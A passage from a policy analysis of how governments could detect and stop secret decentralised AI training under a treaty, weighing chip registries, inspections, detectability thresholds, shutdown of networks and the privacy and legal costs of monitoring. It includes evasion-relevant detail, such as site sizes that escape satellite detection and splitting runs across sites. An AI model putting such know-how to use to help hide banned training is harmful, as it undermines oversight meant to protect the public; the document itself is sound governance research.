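| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and nobody seems to have tested any of the measures on a hidden training run.

A **chip registry** would record who owns each AI chip and when it changes hands. It should work especially well against internet training, which uses chips less efficiently and so needs more of them. Location checks would make the registry harder to cheat. A trusted server would send each chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. If many chips stopped replying at once, that would also be a warning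 sign.

However, today's chips don't have this feature, and manufacturers can't add it to many of the chips they have already sold. Rahman points out that developers can combine different types of chip in one run, so they could use old, untracked chips alongside new, tracked ones. The high rating therefore applies to a future in which most working chips have the feature.

**Whistleblower programmes** could start immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud 10 to 30% of the money it collects as a result. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, says it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 and suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same model to illegal exports of AI chips. He rates the effectiveness of these programmes against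 states as low because one country's programme can't easily reach people working on a secret project in another.

**Challenge inspections** are short-notice visits to sites that inspectors suspect. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia agreed to carry out at each other's nuclear sites. Scher points to a stronger right in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors can visit any site in any member state and the state can't refuse. No member has ever used it, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government with something to hide.

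Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as organisers of a secret project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to rent to them. These might deter people from joining a private run, because they couldn't be sure the organiser was genuine.

Bandwidth caps rate highly against non-state groups because slow connections make internet training much more expensive. Rahman still rejects them because nodes could be in residential areas, so governments would have to keep everyone's connection far below today's speeds. As discussed earlier, he also argues against traffic monitoring because developers could disguise the traffic too easily.

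### Why the memory limit matters

MIRI's original registration threshold was based only on a cluster's speed. But some chips have more memory relative to their speed than others, and a site with more memory can train a larger model. Under the amended rule, a cluster must be registered if it has more speed or more memory than 16 H100 chips.

Rahman estimates that the change would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train on its own from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Developers would have to waste computing, either by training a smaller model on more text than it can make good use of or by splitting a larger one between sites. To train a model of equal quality, they would need about five times as many sites. MIRI said in an early summary that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. In a later paper, Rahman estimates an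 increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Rahman expects little inconvenience for other chip owners, since ordinary workstations and servers with eight H100s fall well below the limit.

The change wouldn't make it more expensive to exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the cheapest way to do so in Rahman's simulations already stays within the memory threshold. It would mainly affect larger runs.

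### More sites, more chances of discovery

Every extra site means more chips to buy and more premises, power and internet connections to arrange. Somebody also has to install and repair the machines. Rahman cites Meta's experience training a model on 16,384 H100s, in which hardware failed about once every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the 29 servers that could reach MIRI's limit in 100 days would have about 11 failures over that period. Some would need a technician or a replacement part, which would involve people who might notice something.

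The risk of discovery adds up across sites as it does across recruits. If the authorities had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of noticing each site, their chance of noticing at least one would be about 26% with 30 sites and 78% with 150. The memory limit could therefore make whistleblowers and inspections more effective, even though it doesn't detect anything.

This argument is strongest for very large runs. MIRI describes a secret network of tens of thousands of nodes, where it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician reported it. In Rahman's simulations, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes thousands of sites, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes a few dozen, and a run at MIRI's limit takes only a handful. A few trusted people could look after a handful of sites, so the high rating for whistleblower programmes seems too optimistic for the smallest runs the treaty bans.

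A developer could also use fewer sites by training for longer. Rahman estimates that companies now have little reason to train a model for much longer than about four and a half months, because a later run on better chips with better methods would overtake it. Under a treaty that slowed progress, the limit would be about two years. A run that long could reach the same total computation with roughly a fifth as many sites, but each site would have to stay hidden for much longer. Rahman expects some developers, including those training the most capable models, to choose long runs.

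### How small a site can be before it disappears

Investigators could also look for the buildings themselves. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of chips already under control, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them, and only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

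Their main finding is that, if nobody is trying to hide, facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much harder to detect below that. Cooling is the main reason:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | little else, because the building needs only about 2,000 m² |
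| 1,000 | about 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | almost any business; it fits in a 12-metre container |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so cooling towers on a small building are suspicious.

Electricity records show the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power.

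Koopmanschap and Barten are careful about the figure of 10,000, which comes from a single analysis of satellite images. The software in that analysis found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the result doesn't show whether the software can detect sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten say that investigators might find smaller sites with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. Deliberate hiding would make sites harder to find. They can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

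How much this matters depends on the compute limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A single site would need about 16,000 H100s at full rated speed to reach that in two years, so satellites would probably find it unless someone hid it. Dividing the work between a few sites would bring each below 10,000, so internet training is a problem even for these looser proposals.

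Looking for buildings would hardly help find a run at MIRI's limit, because the 117 H100s that could finish it in 100 days at full speed would look unremarkable from outside even if they were all in one room. Spreading them out mainly helps the developer legally, since an unregistered site with 117 H100s breaks the treaty by itself, while an inspector who finds one small site still has to show that it is part of something larger.

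If governments tracked all new chips, finding hidden ones would mostly be a one-off task. But many chips are already in use, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million can't be traced to an owner from public information. These chips aren't necessarily hidden, and a government with access to sales records could probably trace many of them. However, if a tenth of the million were hidden and each was as fast as an H100, the hidden chips could support more than 800 simultaneous runs at MIRI's limit.

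### What one node could prove

If investigators find a rack of chips at a small site, the rack may be legal by itself. To prove a violation of MIRI's treaty, they would have to show that the chips were training a model with machines elsewhere, and that the whole run exceeded a limit or lacked approval.

A node like those in Covenant-72B could provide strong evidence of both, because it held the whole model and the other nodes' storage addresses. If its logs also showed how many rounds the run had completed, investigators could estimate the total amount of text:

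6,190 rounds × 16.9 updates per round × 11.8 million tokens per update ≈ 1.2 trillion tokens

That is about 12% above the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant AI declared, so someone could have estimated the size of the run from one participant's machine.

Other designs would reveal less. A node that holds only part of a model, as in Pluralis-8B, might not show how much text the whole network had processed. An INTELLECT-2 node that only answered problems could show which versions of the model it had received, but it never received the other nodes' addresses. If the logs were gone, the owner could claim that the site was training its own small model. Rahman accepts that a regulator might not be able to prove that a node belonged to a larger run.

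### Can anyone stop the run?

Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider what happens after governments detect a violation. The authorities can cut the power to a single data centre, but removing one node from a run over the internet may achieve very little. Nodes left the Pluralis-8B run 607 times in 40 days, and it still finished. Kryś and colleagues note that a network can reorganise itself after losing machines, and that replacements can get the instructions they need from the remaining nodes. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a network at the same time.

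There may be easier places to intervene. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between runs that send their updates through a central server and runs in which an organisation coordinates the nodes. A government can target the server or the organisation. INTELLECT-2 updated its model on only one trusted cluster, so closing that cluster would have ended the training. Covenant-72B's participants all stored their updates at Cloudflare, which could have closed their accounts. That would have interrupted the run, but the participants had copies of the model and could have continued with another storage company. Neither approach would work against a network with no central server and no coordinator.

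In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024), the founder of Pluralis, proposes that participants train a model together in exchange for part ownership, with no one able to extract a full copy. If such a network succeeded, the model would keep running as long as enough participants stayed online to hold all its parts. To shut it down, participants would have to withdraw their machines at about the same time, and each would lose their income from the model. Long considers this "No-Off Problem" the most significant long-term risk of his proposal.

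As an emergency measure, Long suggests joining the run and deliberately sending it bad updates. This could work if the network checked only some of the updates and punished cheats by taking their deposits, because a government could afford to keep losing deposits. It would fail if the network could check every update reliably and with little computation, so better protection against saboteurs would also make a network harder to stop. In that case, Long says, physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. Sabotage also requires a network that accepts strangers, which a private run would not.

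Long still believes that his approach would reduce risk overall. He argues that shared ownership would weaken the race between companies, that outsiders could see how participants trained the model, and that nobody could remove its safety features without the group's agreement. These benefits depend on a design that open runs haven't generally used; anyone can download Covenant-72B, for example. Openness would help outsiders notice a dangerous run but wouldn't make the participants stop.

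It may still be possible in practice to shut down some networks that call themselves decentralised. Sam Dare accused Jacob Steeves of shutting down the infrastructure of Covenant AI's subnets on Bittensor, according to The Block, in addition to the disputed charge that he cut off the company's rewards. By then, Covenant-72B had been finished for about a month.

### How large could the missed runs become?

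Epoch AI thinks internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It sees no fundamental technical barrier, but doubts that anyone will gather enough computing power. The richest companies have little reason to try, because they can afford data centres, which are more efficient. Kryś and colleagues also expect those companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any improvement that small networks discover. The researchers think governments might not need to intervene if internet-trained models stayed far behind and defences against misuse kept up.

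*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses an argument by Mueller, a sceptic of regulation, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing". He thinks that controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper treats this as the strongest objection to regulating AI through hardware, and warns that if internet training keeps growing, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically.

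Epoch AI's forecast is more reassuring for a scheme aimed at frontier models than for MIRI's treaty, which bans far smaller runs. Epoch AI notes that if a government's rules depend on training happening in large data centres, internet training limits which models it can regulate.

The forecast also assumes that the frontier keeps moving, which it would not do in a successful pause. If internet runs still grew 20-fold a year during the pause, they would close a 1,000-fold gap in about 2.3 years instead of five and a half.

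That rate would be hard to sustain under a ban. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier AI research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people expect the authorities to enforce the law.

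## What would the monitoring cost in privacy?

Nearly everyone whose records a monitor would handle has nothing to do with AI training. If investigators searched 100 million internet lines for the 24 or so nodes that submitted updates in an average Covenant-72B round, they would examine about four million uninvolved lines per node. If they searched 10,000 long-term server rentals instead, they would examine about 400 other customers per node. Both pool sizes are hypothetical, but the gap between them is realistic. A Bittensor subnet is a much smaller pool, with 256 places by default, and its participants join publicly.

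The cost also depends on how revealing the records are, who holds them and for how long.

| Monitoring | What it collects | Uninvolved people affected | Who holds the data, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk flow records | Endpoints, times and volumes of connections | Potentially every internet user in a country | Network operators, for as long as they choose or the law requires |
| Cloud customer records | Names, billing details, IP addresses, hardware use | Other customers of the rental companies | The companies, plus any central body they report to |
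| Blockchain analysis | Transfers, and guesses about who owns each wallet | Anyone whose wallet has dealt with a suspect's | The public, permanently; analysts keep their guesses privately |
| Financial reports | Names, accounts, amounts and reasons for suspicion | Customers whose payments look unusual | Banks, usually for five years in the US, and government agencies |
| Watching chat groups and code sites | Posts, usernames, code and contacts | Researchers, hobbyists and other members | Whoever copies them, often with no fixed limit |

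### Flow records and the warrant question

Flow records don't contain messages, but a few weeks of records can still reveal a good deal about a household. They may show when people get up and whether they connect to a clinic, a trade union or a dating service. Shared hosting makes it harder to tell which sites a household visits, since many websites can use the same addresses, but it also makes training runs harder to detect.

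In the United States, the main legal question is whether the government needs a warrant. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that it doesn't protect a customer's records at a bank, because the customer has shared that information with the bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply it to phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been.

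The U.S. Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police looking for a robber had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the robbery. Google's records gave each phone's position about every two minutes. The Court rejected the government's arguments that obtaining data for such a short period wasn't a search and that users had given the data to Google voluntarily.

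Some of the Court's reasoning would fit flow records. It objected that location databases let police look back in time at anybody, including people who weren't under suspicion when the company made the record, and operators' logs would allow the same. The Court also gave weight to people's need for a phone to take part in modern society, and much the same is true of an internet connection.

Other parts of the decision fit flow records less well. Much of it concerns how closely location data follows a person into homes, doctors' offices and political meetings, and a flow record from a fixed line doesn't show anyone's movements. The Court also repeated Carpenter's contrast between location data and "telephone numbers and bank records". A flow record looks a lot like an entry in a list of dialled numbers, plus the volume of data. In 2017, before Carpenter, a federal appeals court ruled in *United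 States v. Ulbricht* that the government didn't need a warrant to collect the addresses a suspect's connection communicated with.

So the question remains open. Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, quoted in Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, thinks *Chatrie* "plants the seeds" for arguments that other kinds of mass surveillance need a warrant too.

If flow records did require a warrant, a search of a whole country would be hard to justify. A warrant has to be specific, and Chatrie's lawyers argued that the one in his case wasn't, partly because Google had to search millions of people's data to find a handful (Fritze 2026, *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*). The Court left that point to the lower courts. A warrant also requires probable cause, and in the earlier example of a national search, only about one alert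 in a hundred was correct. A judge would be unlikely to let police enter a building on those odds, so investigators would need more evidence before acting on an alert.

A government may also be able to buy the data. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that the agency buys flow records, including records of connections entirely within the United States. Neither Carpenter nor Chatrie involved a purchase. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate didn't pass it in that Congress.

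European Union law is stricter about collecting the records in the first place. The EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive in 2014 that had made phone and internet companies keep data on all their customers' communications. Its 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net* set out what governments may still do:

- They may order general retention of traffic data for a limited time if they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order.
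- They may run automated analysis of everyone's traffic data only in the same circumstances.
- To fight serious crime, they may order companies to keep data on particular groups or places, or to preserve data they already hold.
- They may require companies to keep the IP addresses from which people connect, for no longer than strictly necessary.

A permanent search of all traffic for training runs would count as automated analysis, so a government would have to argue that secret AI training was a threat of that kind. It might succeed if a treaty described such training as a danger to humanity, but a general wish to enforce a limit on FLOP probably wouldn't be enough. In April 2024 the Court became more permissive about IP addresses, allowing general retention of them to fight ordinary offences, provided that companies store them in a way that prevents detailed conclusions about people's private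 lives. Those records would help an investigator identify who was using a known address, but wouldn't help find the address in the first place.

### Cloud customers and the size of the threshold

Rental companies already know who their customers are, so monitoring would reduce privacy mainly when they pass that information on. Under the US Stored Communications Act, investigators can generally get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena. They need a court order supported by specific facts for other records, such as connection logs, and normally get a warrant for the contents of files.

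Chatrie supports treating stored files as private. The Court compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are on Google's servers. The updates that Covenant-72B's participants stored at Cloudflare seem closer to documents than to bank records. But a participant who publishes the keys to that storage on a blockchain, as participants did in Gauntlet's 2025 test, can hardly expect the files to stay private.

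Requests like these start from a suspicion. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal and Seferis and Fist's detection method, companies would instead report information routinely, and whoever received the reports would have a list of who is doing large-scale computing. Many of the customers listed would themselves be companies, which might worry more about trade secrets than personal privacy. A drug developer, for example, may not want anyone to know that it has just rented 200 servers.

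The threshold determines how many people end up on such a list. At the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold that Seferis and Fist suggest, a customer with one server of eight H100s would have to run it at full speed for about four years before triggering a report. At the much lower threshold that would suit MIRI's treaty, the same customer would trigger one in about two weeks, so university groups and small start-ups would regularly appear on the list, even when they weren't training language models.

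### Wallets, exchanges and banks

Investigators don't need a warrant to read a public blockchain. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), a federal appeals court also applied *Miller*'s reasoning to the customer records of a cryptocurrency exchange. An investigator in the United States who has traced a node's earnings to an exchange can therefore often learn the account holder's name without a warrant.

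Courts have also accepted blockchain tracing as evidence. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, a service that disguised where bitcoins came from. The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. That ruling doesn't show that every tracing method is reliable, and a wrong link between two wallets does more harm if prosecutors can use it in court.

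Exchanges also share identities with each other under the travel rule, which requires an exchange sending cryptocurrency to another to pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. The US rule applies from $3,000, and the EU's has covered transfers of any size since the end of 2024. Since January 2026, a second EU rule, DAC8, has required exchanges and wallet companies to report customers' identities, trades, deposits, withdrawals and year-end holdings to tax authorities. EU member states will start sharing these data with each other automatically in September 2027. BTC-ECHO's *Trump greift durch* (2026) notes that wallets whose owners hold their own keys fall outside DAC8 unless the owner pays in or cashes out through a regulated platform.

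A European participant who sold training rewards on an exchange would appear in a tax database alongside everyone else who sold cryptocurrency. But the authorities collect this data for tax purposes, and using it to look for AI training would need a separate legal basis.

The United States has moved the other way. On 5 October 2026, its financial-intelligence agency, FinCEN, withdrew two proposed rules, according to The Block's *Treasury withdraws crypto mixing rule* (2026). The first, from 2020, concerned wallets whose owners hold their own keys, as Bittensor participants normally do. Banks and exchanges would have had to keep records of transactions with such wallets above $3,000 and report those above $10,000. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026) points out that this would have covered people who transacted with an institution's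 customers but weren't customers themselves.

That rule would have caught some training payments. A participant who cashed out $14,000 a month, the equal share calculated earlier for a rented run, would have triggered a report every time. So would anyone who moved $14,000 of savings from their own wallet to an exchange.

The second proposal, from 2023, concerned mixing, which means obscuring where a payment came from. Its definition of mixing included using a wallet only once, swapping one cryptocurrency for another and letting users delay a transaction. Many people do these things for ordinary reasons, and a participant paid in TAO might well swap it for something easier to spend. Banks would have reported wallet addresses, IP addresses and a description of the activity. Crypto Valley Journal's *FinCEN abandons its planned crypto travel rule* (2026) notes that the IP addresses would have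 given FinCEN data about people's connections as well as their payments. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase objected that without a minimum amount, banks would have to report large numbers of transactions that nobody considered suspicious.

FinCEN said it withdrew the mixing rule because of the burden on banks and a possible "chilling effect on legitimate activity", though it still believes that criminals use mixers to hinder investigations. For the wallet rule, it said only that it wanted regulations to suit their purpose. Existing duties haven't changed, including banks' duty to report suspicious transactions. Banks aren't allowed to tell a customer that they have filed such a report, so somebody wrongly suspected of funding a training run might never get a chance to explain.

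In 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the law let the Treasury block property, but the court found that a program nobody can alter isn't property, because nobody can own it or exclude others from using it. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

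This could matter for a network like Psyche, where a program on a blockchain coordinates each run. If nobody could alter the program, a US attempt to sanction it under the same law would face the same objection, though a court elsewhere might decide differently and Congress could write a new law. The government could still pursue the people who run the nodes, but it would need to identify them, which would reduce privacy.

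### Lawful research and association

Anyone may read a public chat group, and US law gives little protection to people who confide in an informant. The Supreme Court held in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) that someone who talks about a crime to a supposed friend takes the risk that the friend will report it. So an investigator who joined a training network under an assumed name would probably not need a warrant. European data protection law is stricter, since it can apply to personal information that people have made public themselves.

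The law gives membership lists some protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights organisation to name its members, because fear of exposure would deter people from joining. A training run's contributors differ from civil rights activists, and a government enforcing a treaty would have a much stronger reason to ask for their names than Alabama had. But many contributors join partly for political reasons. Long, for example, wants publicly owned models that the large companies can't control.

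A monitor would also collect information about people whose activities would be legal even under MIRI's draft treaty. Pluralis' two smaller public runs, for example, would have needed no approval, but a monitor would have had to measure them to establish that, and might have kept the usernames of people who lent a graphics card.

The prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, shows why programmers might worry. A jury convicted him in 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on two more serious charges. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports on a hearing in April 2026, where his lawyers argued that ordinary people also use the software and that maintaining it doesn't make him an accomplice of criminals who use it. They also say that upholding the case against him would criminalise publishing software,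 violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Prosecutors said he had helped money launderers and profited from it. The judge didn't rule that day, and prosecutors wanted to retry the two remaining charges in October 2026.

Code for distributed training could raise a similar question under a ban. DiLoCo and its successors are useful to companies that train lawfully across several data centres, and an open-source developer can't control who else downloads the code. Unlike Storm, most of these developers receive nothing from their users. If prosecutors charged developers of general-purpose software, researchers would have good reason to stop publishing, including those who study how to detect distributed training runs.

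Monitoring could also affect a lawful industry. Kryś and colleagues estimate that six start-ups working on decentralised AI had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. They also see a privacy benefit in the technology. Much useful data is private, such as conversations, car telemetry and security camera footage, and its owners don't want to give it to an AI company. Training over the internet lets each owner keep their data and send only updates, so the data need not cross a border.

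These projects would produce the kind of traffic a detector looks for, because regular updates between separate sites are a sign of a training run whether the participants are evading a treaty or protecting their customers' data. Registering the projects would let investigators rule them out quickly, but it would also require people who chose the technology for privacy to identify themselves to a government.

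### How much intrusion is acceptable?

Buterin's programme, which he calls d/acc, favours technologies that protect people without giving anybody more power over them. In an earlier essay, from 2023, he warned that surveillance technology already helps authoritarian governments crack down on their opponents. His hardware pause reflects that concern. It exempts consumer machines, and its all-or-nothing signatures don't require anybody to know what a particular machine is computing. A government would need to know where large numbers of chips are, but it wouldn't need anyone's flow records or bank statements. Buterin accepts that, as a result, his scheme will miss training on hardware it doesn't cover.

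Verification researchers who want a stricter pause accept more intrusion, though they direct most of it at chips and the organisations that own them. Rahman's registry, inspections and suggested audits of organisations suspected of hiding purchases all work this way. Scher's sting operations are more intrusive, since they involve deceiving people who may have no intention of breaking the law. These researchers argue that if one secret run could lead to a catastrophe, searching some innocent people's records would be a minor harm by comparison. People who doubt that one run could do so have little reason to accept the searches.

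Developers of decentralised AI tend to see openness as the better safeguard. Long argues that users of a closed model can't know whether its developer has built in harmful behaviour that appears only in particular situations, whereas participants in an open run know the data and the training method. For example, he says AI tutors controlled by a few companies could shape how a generation thinks about oligopolies. He also argues that countries without frontier developers live under rules made by the few governments that have them, and that contributing machines to a shared model would give their citizens a say.

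That argument is strongest as an objection to secret training, and open developers and regulators could agree on it. Openness doesn't help if the model itself is dangerous, even if everyone understands how it was trained. Developers would also stop publishing their runs if a ban made that the quickest way to get caught.

Much of the disagreement is about how much computing a dangerous model needs. Governments can monitor large data centers without examining anyone else, but to find a few dozen servers they have to examine ordinary businesses. As better training methods reduce the computing needed, governments would have to intrude further on privacy to maintain the same level of safety.

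Rahman's burden ratings range from "very low" for whistleblower programmes to "extreme" for bandwidth caps. They are brief judgements, not a privacy analysis, and he doesn't say what data each measure would collect or how long anyone could keep it. He explains some of the ratings but not the one for traffic monitoring, and he doesn't rate financial monitoring.

His "medium" rating for traffic monitoring seems too low if investigators would analyse every household's flow records, but about right if they would look only at the lines connected to a known node. His "low" rating for the chip registry is reasonable if the registry covers only data-centre chips. It would be much harder to defend if the registry also covered gaming cards, which did most of the computing for Pluralis-8B, because the government would then be tracking the location of computers in people's homes.

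### Designs that collect less

Investigators could start with public sources, such as announcements, dashboards, blockchains and model releases, and ask for private records only once these or an informant had given them a lead. Most people's records would stay private. A tip is probably the least intrusive source, because it comes from somebody who already knows about the run. This method would find open runs but miss private or state-backed ones unless somebody talked. It would also put the most scrutiny on the developers who publish most, which would give them a reason to publish less.

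Network operators, rental companies and exchanges could keep their own records, and investigators would need a warrant or court order to see them. No government would then hold a copy of a whole country's traffic that officials could later search for journalists' sources or political opponents. But investigators could no longer freely compare different companies' records, and they need that comparison to detect a training run split among several companies. For nodes abroad, they would need help from each country's courts, which could take months.

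The companies might also stop keeping the records. Jacobs reports that Google has begun storing more location data on users' own devices and less on its servers. If cloud companies or network operators did something similar, investigators with a warrant would find no records to collect from them. A law could require the companies to keep the data, but in the EU that would conflict with the rulings on bulk retention.

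**Investigators could ask narrow questions in stages.** The Chatrie warrant is a rough model. Google first supplied location data without names for 19 users, police then asked for more detail about some of them, and Google finally identified three. In a search for a training run, investigators could first request a list, without names, of the accounts that had read files from a known storage address. They would then ask for several weeks of timing data on the accounts that followed a regular schedule, and would ask for names only for those that still matched.

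This protects nearly everyone, although Google still had to search its whole database to answer the first question, as Chatrie's lawyers complained. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* (2026) advises investigators that their warrants now need to limit what they collect about uninvolved people. Limiting the scope of each request also doesn't limit the number of requests. Google received its first geofence request in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to Jacobs.

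The drawback for detection is that the method needs a known storage address or node to start from. It would probably have worked well on Covenant-72B but less well on a run whose nodes connect to one another, and it would not find the first node of a run that left no public trace.

**Deleting the data quickly would limit the harm to privacy.** A week of flow records would contain about 480 of Covenant-72B's rounds, and a month about 2,000. If software can recognise the pattern at all, a month should be enough. Deleting older records would prevent anyone from reconstructing years later what a person had been doing.

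Keeping records for only a month would also make it harder to find out who took part and how large the run was. Covenant-72B's participants came and went over three months, so one month's records would cover about a third of the rounds and miss many participants who had already left. Investigators would have to get information about the other rounds from a node's own logs or from someone who took part. An order to preserve data once a suspicion arises would help from then on, but it couldn't recover what the companies had already deleted.

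Short retention wouldn't necessarily make bulk collection lawful. German law once required companies to keep most traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this requirement was incompatible with EU law because it covered almost everybody's data.
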